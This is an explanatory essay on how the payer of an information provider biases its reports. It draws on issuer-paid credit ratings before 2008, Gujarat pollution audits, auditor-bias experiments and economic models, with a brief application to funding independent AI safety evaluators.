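# How to make information providers report accurately when their customers are not the people who rely on them: lessons from credit ratings for forecasters and AI evaluators

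## The problem: one party buys the report and another relies on it

Credit ratings, audits, forecasts and AI safety evaluations are reports that let people act on questions they have not investigated themselves. Each involves three roles. The provider is the person or organisation that produces the report, the client hires or pays the provider, and the relying party uses the report to make a decision. Sometimes the client is also the relying party, as when a house buyer hires a surveyor, and then a provider who wants more work has a clear reason to be accurate. In many markets the client and the relying party are different people, and the provider is often judging its own client.

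A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds pays a credit rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay, and investors read the grade for free when they decide whether to buy. This arrangement is usually called issuer-pays, because the company issuing the bond pays for the rating. *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) cites an estimate that the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, get around 90 percent of their revenue from the borrowers they rate.

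Factory inspection in the Indian state of Gujarat has the same problem. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm, and the state's pollution regulator is supposed to rely on the firm's readings. Much of the best evidence on the subject comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

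AI evaluation is the newest case. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models and test their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty is the provider and Anthropic the client. The relying parties are everyone else who needs to know whether the models are safe, including regulators, business customers and the public. Anthropic pays for the work, but it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

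### How reports go wrong

The obvious worry is shading, which means moving a report away from what the provider believes, in the direction someone rewards. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues sent independent technicians to repeat the auditors' measurements at plants under the ordinary system. By that comparison, 29 percent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a very low reading.

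A provider can also fail to find out the facts. Auditors and plants in Gujarat told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of about 24,000. Even the higher figure was well below the cost of an honest audit for most plants in the sample, because the rules require visits in three seasons of the year, a full set of samples each time, and analysis at a certified laboratory. The researchers inferred from these prices that auditors often skipped measurements and filled in numbers on some other basis, which is a fairly safe inference. In practice, neglect and shading can be hard to separate, because an auditor who has not taken a reading still has to write one down, and the client has a preference about what it should be.

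The hardest inaccuracy to deal with is a bias towards the client that the provider does not notice. The main statement of this idea comes from company accounting. US law requires listed companies to pay outside auditors to check their financial reports. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, pointed out that organisations therefore hire, pay and can fire the people who audit them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that intentional corruption was probably the exception in such cases and unconscious bias far more common. They called the process moral seduction.

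The bias starts unnoticed, through ordinary habits of thought. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They also find it easier to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one of their own, and approving the client's proposals is most of what a company auditor does. Each approval then makes it harder to object later. In one illustration, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor is endorsing a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are committing fraud by hiding it together.

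Much of that argument extrapolates from general psychology, and its authors concede that they have only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire lowers audit quality. Three of them, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, later ran direct tests in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

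A difference of eight percentage points is not huge, and when the auditors made their own valuations the difference was not statistically significant. But the cases were hypothetical, no fee depended on the answer and nobody had to justify an opinion to a client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

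A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing that the bias is sincere. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same file on a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their own side. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Advisers who had slanted their reports only to please their clients should now have dropped the slant, because it could lose them the bonus. The panel's figure was $14 million, but sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Although the buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, their average was $4.2 million below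 the panel's figure.

The participants were mostly young people playing for a few dollars, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about professional firms. Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gain and some the prospect of further business from the client, but the form of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even the flat-fee advisers leaned, though they had nothing to gain from it.

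That matters for design because the usual remedies assume that a provider knows when its report is biased. The threat of prosecution, for example, works on someone who is choosing to deceive. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its members looked for an email or memo that would prove an audit was corrupt, and the accounting industry's lobbyists pointed out that there was none. But as Moore and colleagues observed in 2006, an auditor who believes their own opinion will never write such a memo. Another remedy, which AI companies also use, is to promise that the fee does not depend on the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that no payment to an outside assessor is ever contingent on the results. Such a rule removes one reason to shade a report, but it does nothing about the bias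 that comes from working for the client.

### Why the relying party does not simply buy the report

If the trouble comes from the client's money, one remedy is for investors, regulators or the public to pay instead. This arrangement, called investor-pays, is sometimes used, but information is hard to sell. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) revisits the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

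Copying makes it harder to charge investors for a report. Suppose a report costs $50,000 to produce and each of 1,000 investors would make $200 more by reading it. The report is worth $200,000 to them together, four times its cost, but no single investor will spend $50,000 to gain $200. The provider could sell subscriptions for $100 each, but once a few investors have subscribed, the others can hear the conclusion from a colleague or guess it from the price at which the subscribers are trading. Each investor does best by waiting for someone else to pay, and if enough of them wait, nobody produces the report. Having every investor do the research separately would also be wasteful, since the research costs the same however many people use the result.

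The client does not have this problem. A borrower that expects a rating to save it more than $50,000 in interest will pay the whole cost alone and be glad for everyone to read it. But this means the borrower is paying for a rating that it expects to like. Often the law requires the client to get a report, as in Gujarat, where the regulator can close a plant that files no audit. The client also controls access. An auditor cannot sample a factory's chimney unless the factory lets them in, and an outside evaluator cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer allows it.

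So clients pay for reasons beyond historical accident. Sangiorgi and Spatt go further and defend the arrangement for credit ratings. They point out that a provider funded by subscriptions wants market prices to reveal as little as possible, because investors will not buy information they can infer from prices. Having the issuer pay creates a conflict of interest, but it makes the information public.

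### What a favourable report is worth

Some economists doubt that the conflict does much harm. They argue that everyone knows who pays the rating agencies, so sensible investors should allow for it, as readers allow for the enthusiasm of a job reference. A small example shows how much this helps investors.

Suppose there are 100 products, 50 sound and 50 unsound. A sound product is worth $100 to its buyer, an unsound one is worth nothing, and each costs $60. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they rely on a provider that passes or fails each product. The provider passes all the sound products and a share *s* of the unsound ones, so 50 + 50*s* products pass, and the chance that a passed product is sound is 50/(50 + 50*s*), or 1/(1 + *s*). Suppose also that buyers know *s* exactly and never act against their own interest.

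| Share of unsound products passed | Products passed | Chance that a passed product is sound | Average worth of a passed product | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% | $100 | $2,000 |
| 50% | 75 | 67% | $67 | $500 |
| 100% | 100 | 50% | $50 | $0 |

With an honest provider, buyers take the 50 sound products and make $40 on each. When half of the unsound products pass, a pass still means something, because the odds have risen from one in two to two in three. Buyers take all 75 and make less than $7 on each. When everything passes, the odds are what they were before anyone wrote a report. A passed product is worth $50 on average and costs $60, so buyers stay away and 50 perfectly good products go unsold. (The pass stops being any use to these buyers before that point, once *s* goes above two-thirds.)

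Discounting is worth doing, because a trusting buyer who took all 100 products in the last case would lose $1,000, while the sceptical buyer loses nothing. But the sceptic cannot get back the $2,000. Knowing that a third of the 75 passed products are bad corrects the buyer's estimate of their average value, but it doesn't show which 25 to avoid. Letting the price move doesn't help either. If passed products sell for $67, buyers break even, the makers of sound products get $33 less than their goods are worth, and the makers of unsound ones collect $67 for something worthless.

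If an auditor always reports ten units below the true reading, the regulator can recover the true reading by adding ten. But the Gujarat readings clustered just under the limit, and a reading in that cluster could have come from a plant that complied or from one that did not. No correction can separate the two. Correcting a bias also requires knowing its size, which the advisers in the valuation experiment could not have disclosed accurately even if they had tried.

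Kovbasyuk reaches a similar answer with a formal model in which every buyer is fully rational. If ratings were exact and buyers believed them, the seller could secretly offer the rater a bonus for the top rating, and the rater would be tempted to give it whatever the truth was. Buyers foresee this, so they don't trust exact ratings. They can still trust broad grades, because a secret bonus for a broad top grade is expensive and gains the seller little. The seller must pay the bonus across the whole range of quality that the grade covers, and buyers value the grade only at the average of that range. Ratings are therefore right on average but too coarse to be of much use. The model is simplified, and in its basic form the rater learns about the product at no cost and buyers have no other source of information. The result also depends on the payments being secret, since exact ratings become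 possible again if buyers can see what the seller pays for each rating.

A designer who wants reports to keep distinguishing what is sound from what is unsound has to decide who pays the provider, who chooses it, and which reports a client may keep private. The designer also has to decide how much the provider's pay should depend on accuracy once the truth is known. Where the truth comes late or never, someone has to check the reports in another way. Finally, the designer has to decide what a provider stands to lose, in reputation, in court or with a regulator, when a report turns out to be wrong.

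## How credit ratings came to mislead investors

For their first sixty years or so, credit rating agencies worked for investors. John Moody began in 1909 with a simple set of grades for railway bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, and his firm sold its ratings to people considering buying the bonds. The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB, down to D for a borrower that has defaulted, or failed to pay what it owed. Bonds graded BBB or higher are investment grade, and traders call the rest junk.

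The early grades were useful because they separated stronger borrowers from weaker ones. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) cites a study of the years 1900 to 1943 in which 10 percent of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with more than 40 percent of the debt just below investment grade. Those years include the Great Depression, which helps explain why even the top grade had a high default rate.

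### Why borrowers began to pay

Around 1970 the main agencies stopped relying on subscribers and began to charge the borrowers they rated. S&P did not start charging companies until 1974, and the delay later let researchers compare its ratings under the two arrangements.

*Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) gives several reasons why agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging borrowers. Subscribers could photocopy ratings and share them with people who hadn't paid. The agencies also said that subscriptions no longer paid for enough analysts as bond markets grew more complicated. Borrowers could give the agencies private information about their finances, which subscribers could not. When subscribers paid, the agencies worked from the same public documents as everyone else, and their ratings did no better than other measures of risk.

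Copying explains why subscriptions brought in too little money, but not why borrowers agreed to pay. One possible reason is that investors found a rating more convincing when it was informed by private information. Partnoy's explanation is regulation. US regulators had written ratings into some of their rules since the 1930s, and from the mid-1970s they did so far more often. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of approved agencies whose ratings could count for regulatory purposes, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. One early use of these ratings was to let securities brokers keep less capital, meaning their own money to cover losses, if they held highly rated bonds.

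Partnoy calls the power this gave the agencies a "regulatory license". A borrower that paid an approved agency was partly buying permission for regulated institutions to hold its bonds, which was valuable even if nobody learned anything from the rating. This idea doesn't fit the timing of the switch to issuer-pays, which happened a few years before the SEC's list existed, but it better explains why the agencies prospered afterwards. In 1999, well before the crash, Partnoy argued that ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s while the agencies had become richer. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, had told an SEC conference in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in the business.

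The rules also changed what investors wanted from ratings. A fund manager allowed to buy only AAA securities might have a choice of two, one of which pays more interest because traders suspect that it is riskier. The manager may well prefer that one, and be glad that an agency rated it AAA. Lucas (2023) points out in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that investors in this position join borrowers in wanting inflated ratings, so borrowers can shop for a generous agency without anyone complaining. This pressure was widespread by the time of the financial crisis. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, lists banks, insurance companies and pension funds among the institutions legally required to hold highly rated assets.

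### Turning risky loans into top-rated securities

Most of the ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 were for products more complicated than a company's bond. To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors claims on the homeowners' payments. It sells these claims in layers, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order.

Suppose the loans in a pool total $100 million, and the bank sells a top layer of $80 million, a middle layer of $15 million and a bottom layer of $5 million. If homeowners fail to repay $8 million, the bottom layer loses everything, the middle layer loses $3 million and the top layer loses nothing. Investors in the top layer lose money only if total losses pass $20 million. Investors in the lower layers earn more interest in return for taking losses first.

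A pool of poor loans can therefore support a safe top layer, as long as that layer is small enough. This is not dishonest, but the top rating now depends on an estimate of how large total losses could get.

The middle layers were hard to sell, so banks found another use for them. They bought up BBB layers from many mortgage securities, put them in a new pool, and cut that pool into layers too. The result was a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, recounts in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 report, most of the new layers were rated triple-A although the pool consisted largely of lower-rated ones. (CDOs could also hold company loans or bonds, but the mortgage kind did the most damage.)

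The argument for those ratings was diversification. Suppose a CDO holds ten BBB layers, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming worthless, and its own lower layers can absorb the first three failures. If the BBB layers fail independently, the chance of four or more failures, which would cause losses in the top layer, is about 1.3 percent. With a hundred BBB layers and lower layers that can absorb thirty failures, the chance of a loss in the top layer is well under one in a million. But if the BBB layers all fail together or not at all, that chance is 10 percent, however many the CDO holds. So the AAA rating depended on an assumption about correlation, the tendency of the BBB layers to fail at the same time.

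Some investors saw that this assumption was weak. *The Madness*, another chapter of the Commission's report, includes testimony from Sihan Shu, who worked at Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that bet against these securities. Shu explained that each mortgage security already mixed loans from California, Florida and New York. Pooling many of them produced the same geographic mix and added little diversification.

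### How a designer could aim for a grade

The designer of a CDO can change almost everything about it before it goes on sale, whereas a company cannot easily rebuild itself to move from A to AAA. The rating agencies also gave designers free copies of their rating software. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how designers used it.

The agency first sets the probability of failure it will tolerate, which at Fitch was 0.08 percent for a AAA layer over seven years. Its software then simulates many possible futures for the pool and finds the level of loss that the pool should exceed with no more than that probability. Suppose this is 30 percent of the pool. The designer separately calculates how much the pool could lose, in the worst of dozens of economic scenarios, before the top layer missed a payment. If that figure is 30.72 percent, the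 layer passes.

In the simplest case, a 30 percent result means that up to 70 percent of the pool can be AAA. Because AAA investors accept the lowest interest, the designer wants that share to be as large as possible and can keep changing the deal until it barely passes. Such a deal has very little margin for error if the software slightly underestimates the risk. The designer also has a reason to look for assets whose risk the software underestimates. The formula can therefore be wrong for the pools that people choose to build, even if it is accurate for the average pool.

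The agencies' reliance on a few large banks for CDO business added to the pressure. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup put together a large share of all CDOs, and Deutsche Bank and UBS also put together many. An agency that rates thousands of companies loses little business if it annoys one of them, but if it lost one of these banks, it could lose a whole series of deals.

According to Griffin and Tang, the documents for a CDO also typically made its sale conditional on named agencies granting stated minimum grades. The bank and the agency could negotiate the assumptions before the rating was final. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. The first agency then lost most of its income from the deal, and investors saw only the ratings that the bank had accepted.

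The agencies had a lot of income to lose. The three largest increased their combined revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities, according to the chairman's statement at a hearing of the Senate's investigations subcommittee. Froeba (2010), a lawyer who had spent ten years in the group at Moody's that rated CDOs, testified that the firm did not tolerate answers that hurt revenue. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, described its management as fixated on competing with S&P for market share (Barr, 2010, *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P*).

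The agencies had safeguards. Bush lists rating committees, fixed fee schedules and limits on analysts' investments. In 2003 the SEC concluded that such policies dealt with the conflict of interest effectively, but in 2008 its examiners found that some agencies had let people with key roles in rating a deal take part in discussions about the fee.

### What happened to the ratings

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC). The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said at a hearing that Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 mortgage securities over those years (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). In 2006 alone, it gave that grade to 9,029 securities, an average of more than 30 per working day.

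House prices then fell, and many homeowners with subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit histories) stopped paying. The New York Times (2008) followed one security that Goldman Sachs had issued in August 2006, made from $338 million of second mortgages to riskier borrowers. Moody's and S&P both rated its safest layer, worth $165 million, triple-A. Eight months later, Moody's warned that it might downgrade the layer, and within 16 months of its issue the layer was junk.

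The Senate subcommittee found the same pattern on a large scale. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 they had cut many AAA ratings to junk.

Griffin and Tang tracked 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that only 36.9 percent of the original AAA ratings were intact by the end of July 2009. Another 31.2 percent had fallen to CC, a grade close to default, and 3.9 percent had fallen to D. Agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of the AAA layers in CDOs built mainly from mortgage securities, but only 30 percent in those built from company loans.

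### Did the agencies follow their own models?

The published version of that study, Griffin and Tang (2012), provides the best evidence on how these deals got their ratings. Griffin and Tang had data from one of the three large agencies, including the output of its risk model, so they could compare the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the model with the share that was rated AAA.

The agency's model was fairly conventional. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation with the same average inputs, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. But the correlation between the model's results and the agency's ratings was only 0.49. In 84 percent of the cases where the two differed, the agency allowed a larger AAA layer than the model supported. The average difference was 12.1 percentage points of the deal.

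The differences follow a suspicious pattern. In the fifth of deals that did worst under the model, an average of only 42.6 percent of the pool qualified for AAA, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. It added essentially nothing for the fifth that did best. As a result, CDOs with very different pools ended up with AAA layers of fairly similar size.

The agencies had always said that a committee decided each rating and considered things the model left out, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. Such things could have been an innocent explanation for the differences, but Griffin and Tang tested several of them and they did not explain the differences. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades, when they should have held up at least as well as the others if the committees had been adding useful knowledge.

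The second problem was the standard the agency applied. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its limit for AA. This added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, less than the adjustments did, but it is hard to explain as judgement about particular deals. Taking both problems together, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA layer had only enough protection for BBB. In their 2009 draft, they estimated the difference in value at about $94 million per CDO.

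At this agency, the model's output was a better guide than the ratings people reached after adjusting it. This complicates a common lesson from the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that financial firms and rating agencies were to blame for letting mathematical models replace judgement too often.

### Bad incentives or bad models?

The agencies' main defence is that they made an honest mistake. Witt (2010) told the Commission that Moody's, like almost every other major market participant, failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble before 2007, and that the agencies had become scapegoats. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive said that the firm had steadily raised its loss estimates for subprime loans between 2003 and 2006 and had demanded more protection for each grade.

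There is something to this. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS helped to design these securities, kept large amounts of the supposedly safest layers, and suffered some of the biggest losses. Banks that knew the ratings were worthless would presumably have kept less. (The bankers involved earned bonuses on the volume of deals, though, so what was bad for the bank was not always bad for them.)

But not everyone made this mistake. PIMCO, a large investment firm, stopped managing new CDOs before the crash, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was getting worse. One of its managing directors said publicly that the agencies' methods were not strict enough for new kinds of loans with little history. The Senate subcommittee found that analysts inside Moody's and S&P also knew that mortgage lending was becoming riskier. McDaniel's point that Moody's raised its standards is therefore a weak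 defense, because the loans were getting worse at the same time and the higher standards may not have kept up.

A comparison inside a single agency helps separate the two explanations. One department rated new CDOs, which brought in the fees, and another monitored them afterwards. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department rating new deals made more favourable assumptions than the monitoring department. Neither changes in the pools between the two departments' reports nor the 2007 market collapse explained the gap. A mistaken belief about house prices shared by the whole firm would not make the two departments' assumptions differ. The CDOs that got the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. Competition seems to have contributed too, since Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating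 Shopping or Catering?*, found larger adjustments where the rival agency was more lenient.

Ratings could mislead investors without deliberate fraud. SEC examiners reviewed more than two million emails from the agencies and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst complained that the firm's model missed half the risk of a deal and said the firm would rate a deal even if cows had designed it. Finding so few is roughly what one would expect if most analysts had persuaded themselves that each concession was reasonable, as Moore and colleagues suggest auditors do.

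Incentives explain only part of the failure. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA layers deserved BBB on average, which is still investment grade. More than a third of them fell to CC or D within a few years, which would be very surprising for correctly rated BBB securities. The models' inputs must therefore have been badly wrong too, probably including the assumption about correlation. Most likely, incentives pushed ratings above what the models supported, and the models underestimated the risk of many defaults at once. It is plausible, but harder to show, that incentives also made the agencies slow to correct the models.

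Lucas tests whether S&P's ratings became more accurate once the incentive to keep them high disappeared. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 and almost none after the end of 2007, so S&P had no new deals to win by keeping old ratings high, but it still downgraded slowly. In July 2008, UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose all their value. All 257 eventually did, but S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade when UBS named them. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, and that ending payment by issuers would not have made them better.

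The test is imperfect because S&P still had reasons to avoid downgrades. It was rating other products for some of the same banks, and a mass downgrade would have meant admitting to a huge error while investors were looking for someone to blame. Lucas also judges S&P against forecasts from his own research at UBS. Even so, 39 investment-grade ratings on bonds that were about to become worthless is a bad result, especially as market prices already pointed to heavy losses. Lucas does think issuer-pays did harm. In his account, it let S&P make money for decades without needing to be good at judging credit, and S&P lost the ability. If he is right, an incentive can do damage that remains after the incentive is gone.

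Company bonds are the strongest evidence against blaming issuer-pays alone. Companies had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and those ratings held up much better than CDO ratings did. From 1920 to 2008, about 88 percent of AAA-rated companies kept that rating over any given year. The agencies also gave out fewer AAA ratings to companies. By value, 11.6 percent of rated company debt issued between 1997 and 2007 was AAA, compared with 84.1 percent of rated CDO debt. Partnoy warns against reading too much into the record on company bonds, because agencies often downgraded a company only after its troubles were public. This makes the ratings look more accurate than they were when investors needed them, but company bond ratings still suffered nothing like the collapse in CDO ratings.

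Froeba's testimony suggests why. He said Moody's ratings stayed accurate where its market share was not at stake. A single company is a small part of an agency's business, and outsiders can check the company's published accounts. Some companies also default every year, so ratings that are too generous will start to look wrong fairly soon.

### Six questions for any market

The comparison suggests six questions for a designer who wants to know where pressure on a report might enter.

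| Question | Mortgage CDOs before 2008 | Company bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the provider? | The bank selling the deal | The company borrowing the money |
| Who chooses the provider? | The bank, from a few approved agencies | The company, from the same few agencies |
| When does the provider earn its fee? | Mostly when the deal closes, and a few banks bring most of the deals | Often when the bond is issued, but no single company matters much |
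| Who can suppress a report? | The bank, by breaking the contract cheaply | The company, though investors can study its published accounts |
| When does the truth arrive? | Years later, and for most deals at once | A little every year, as some companies default |
| What hangs on the result? | Whether the deal happens at all, and whether regulated investors can buy it | The interest rate, and whether regulated investors can buy the bond |

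Both products have essentially the same answers to "who pays?" and "who chooses?", so asking only those questions would miss most of what went wrong with CDOs. Relying on a client's money is much more dangerous when the client can redesign the product to fit the test, when a few clients provide most of the work, and when it takes years to find out that a report was wrong.

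## Deciding who pays

Ratings of company bonds stayed fairly accurate although the companies paid for them, so a designer need not rule out payment by the party being judged. Other possible payers are the people who rely on the report, the state, an insurer that has agreed to cover the loss, or a pooled fund (money collected by rule from all the judged parties). The choice affects which way the provider is tempted to bias the report, who gets to read it, and how much checking the provider can afford.

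### What happened when S&P began charging borrowers

The best natural experiment comes from S&P's switch in the middle of 1974 from charging investors to charging borrowers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same company bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose afterwards until the two agencies no longer differed.

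Moody's rated the same bonds, so a stronger economy or a general loosening of standards cannot easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings. The rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it saved a borrower roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds from weaker borrowers.

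The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) compared ratings with what later happened to the borrowers. After the switch to issuer-pays, agencies that charged borrowers predicted default better and earlier, relative to agencies that charged investors. Borrowers they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later. Bonsall attributes this to borrowers sharing more private information, some of it good news, with an agency they had hired.

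Both explanations are probably partly right. Private information should matter most for weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge, so the rise in their ratings fits either explanation. It is less clear why private information should favour borrowers who pay higher fees. But this was a single change of business model by one agency, in a market for fairly simple bonds, so it is weak evidence of how clients' payments affect ratings of more complex products such as CDOs.

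### How the payer affects effort

An honest rater can also put in too little effort. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models this problem. In the basic model, the rater cannot lie, but nobody can see how hard it works.

A firm wants $1 million for a project that may be good or bad, and nobody, including the firm, knows which. The rater investigates and gives a high or low rating, which is correct with probability 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is the rater's effort, from 0 to 1/2. With no effort the rating is a coin toss, and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

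If the rater gets a flat fee in advance, it does best to guess, so its pay has to depend on results. The best contract pays only for a high rating followed by success if the project is probably good, and only for a low rating if the project is probably bad. The rater never gets paid for a high rating on a project that fails. Real agencies don't sign contracts like this, but Kashyap and Kovrijnykh treat the payments as a stand-in for reputation, since an agency with a good record can charge more later.

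Raters work harder when being right earns them more, so accuracy depends on how much the person ordering the rating will pay. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's illustrative numbers, a project returns $1.8 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Good projects succeed 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent. If half of all projects are good, the average project returns $1.08 million, so investors would fund it without a rating and the firm would expect to make $80,000. The firm won't pay so much for a rating that it expects to make less than that. A planner who cares only about the total gain has no such limit and can let the rater keep everything the project earns. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following results.

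| Who orders the rating | Chance that the rating is right |
|---|---|
| A planner who can see the rater's effort | 95% |
| A planner who cannot see it | 79% |
| Investors | 76% |
| The firm | 72% |
| The firm, with several agencies cutting fees to win its business | 66% |

Hidden effort does more harm here than the choice of payer. Who pays makes no difference when the average project is not worth funding, because a firm then cannot borrow without a rating and will pay as much for one as anyone else would. Firms are the worst choice of payer in good times, when lenders would fund them even without a rating.

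When investors pay, they order too many ratings. If nearly all projects are good, the cheapest policy is to fund them all unrated. But then one investor could secretly buy a cheap rating, lend only to the firms that rated well, and leave the others to its competitors. So investors always buy ratings, and firms bear the cost through the interest they pay. When projects are good enough on average, this waste outweighs the extra accuracy, and it is better for firms to pay for ratings themselves. Charging investors also requires that subscribers can keep ratings to themselves, because nobody would pay for a rating they could copy.

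Adding a second period to the model also explains why agencies are slow to correct their mistakes. Paying nothing after a mistake gives an agency the strongest incentive to get the first rating right, but leaves it no reason to work on the revision. The best compromise is a low fee after a mistake, which results in a poor revision.

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh assume that only one rating is ordered, so their results don't cover clients who collect several and publish the best. Jarrow and Xu use a different model in *Credit rating accuracy and incentives*. In it, having issuers pay makes ratings inaccurate, but this effect disappears as the number of rated bonds grows. That fits the better record of ratings on company bonds, where the agencies had thousands of clients.

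### A benefit of letting firms pay

A rating can also change how the rated firm behaves. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* that firm-paid ratings can make managers work harder in a way that investor-paid ratings do not.

In their model, the agency receives two noisy signals. One, *S*₁, reflects the manager's effort, and the other, *S*₂, reflects the firm's underlying quality, which the manager cannot change. The agency combines them into a single rating, *R* = *kS*₁ + (1 − *k*)*S*₂, and announces the weight *k* in advance.

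Investors will pay only for news they can trade on. They can infer from the manager's incentives how hard the manager is likely to work, so a signal about effort is worth nothing to them. An agency that sells to investors therefore sets *k* to zero. The manager may have to sell shares before the firm's results arrive, and so has little reason to work hard unless effort raises the share price. Investors foresee this and pay less for the firm. The manager therefore wants a rating that rewards effort, and will spend the firm's money on one. Investors would ignore a rating based on effort alone, but they cannot ignore one that blends the two signals, and working harder improves that rating.

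The effect can be large. If the variance of firms' underlying quality is three times the variance of the noise in each signal, an agency paid by the firm puts two-thirds of the weight on effort and publishes the rating. Each extra dollar of value the manager creates then adds about 75 cents to the expected share price, compared with nothing when investors pay for the rating. Chaigneau and Sahuguet get a similar result for credit ratings, where the manager's reward is cheaper refinancing of the firm's debt.

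This is an argument against simply banning issuer-pays, but the model assumes that the agency sticks to its announced formula. That assumption rules out shaded ratings, which are the main objection to issuer-pays. A designer who wants ratings to reward effort could also write the weights into the rules of a pooled fund.

### Do investor-paid agencies do better?

Some comparisons favour agencies funded by subscribers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, one such agency, which is small. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to spot the risk of default, even after the study adjusted for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. But because the study compared only one agency of each type, it is hard to tell whether Rapid Ratings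 had better incentives or just a better method.

A wider comparison makes the payer look less important. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, a small US agency that built its business on investors' fees. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often, which meant fewer sudden large downgrades but more changes that it later reversed.

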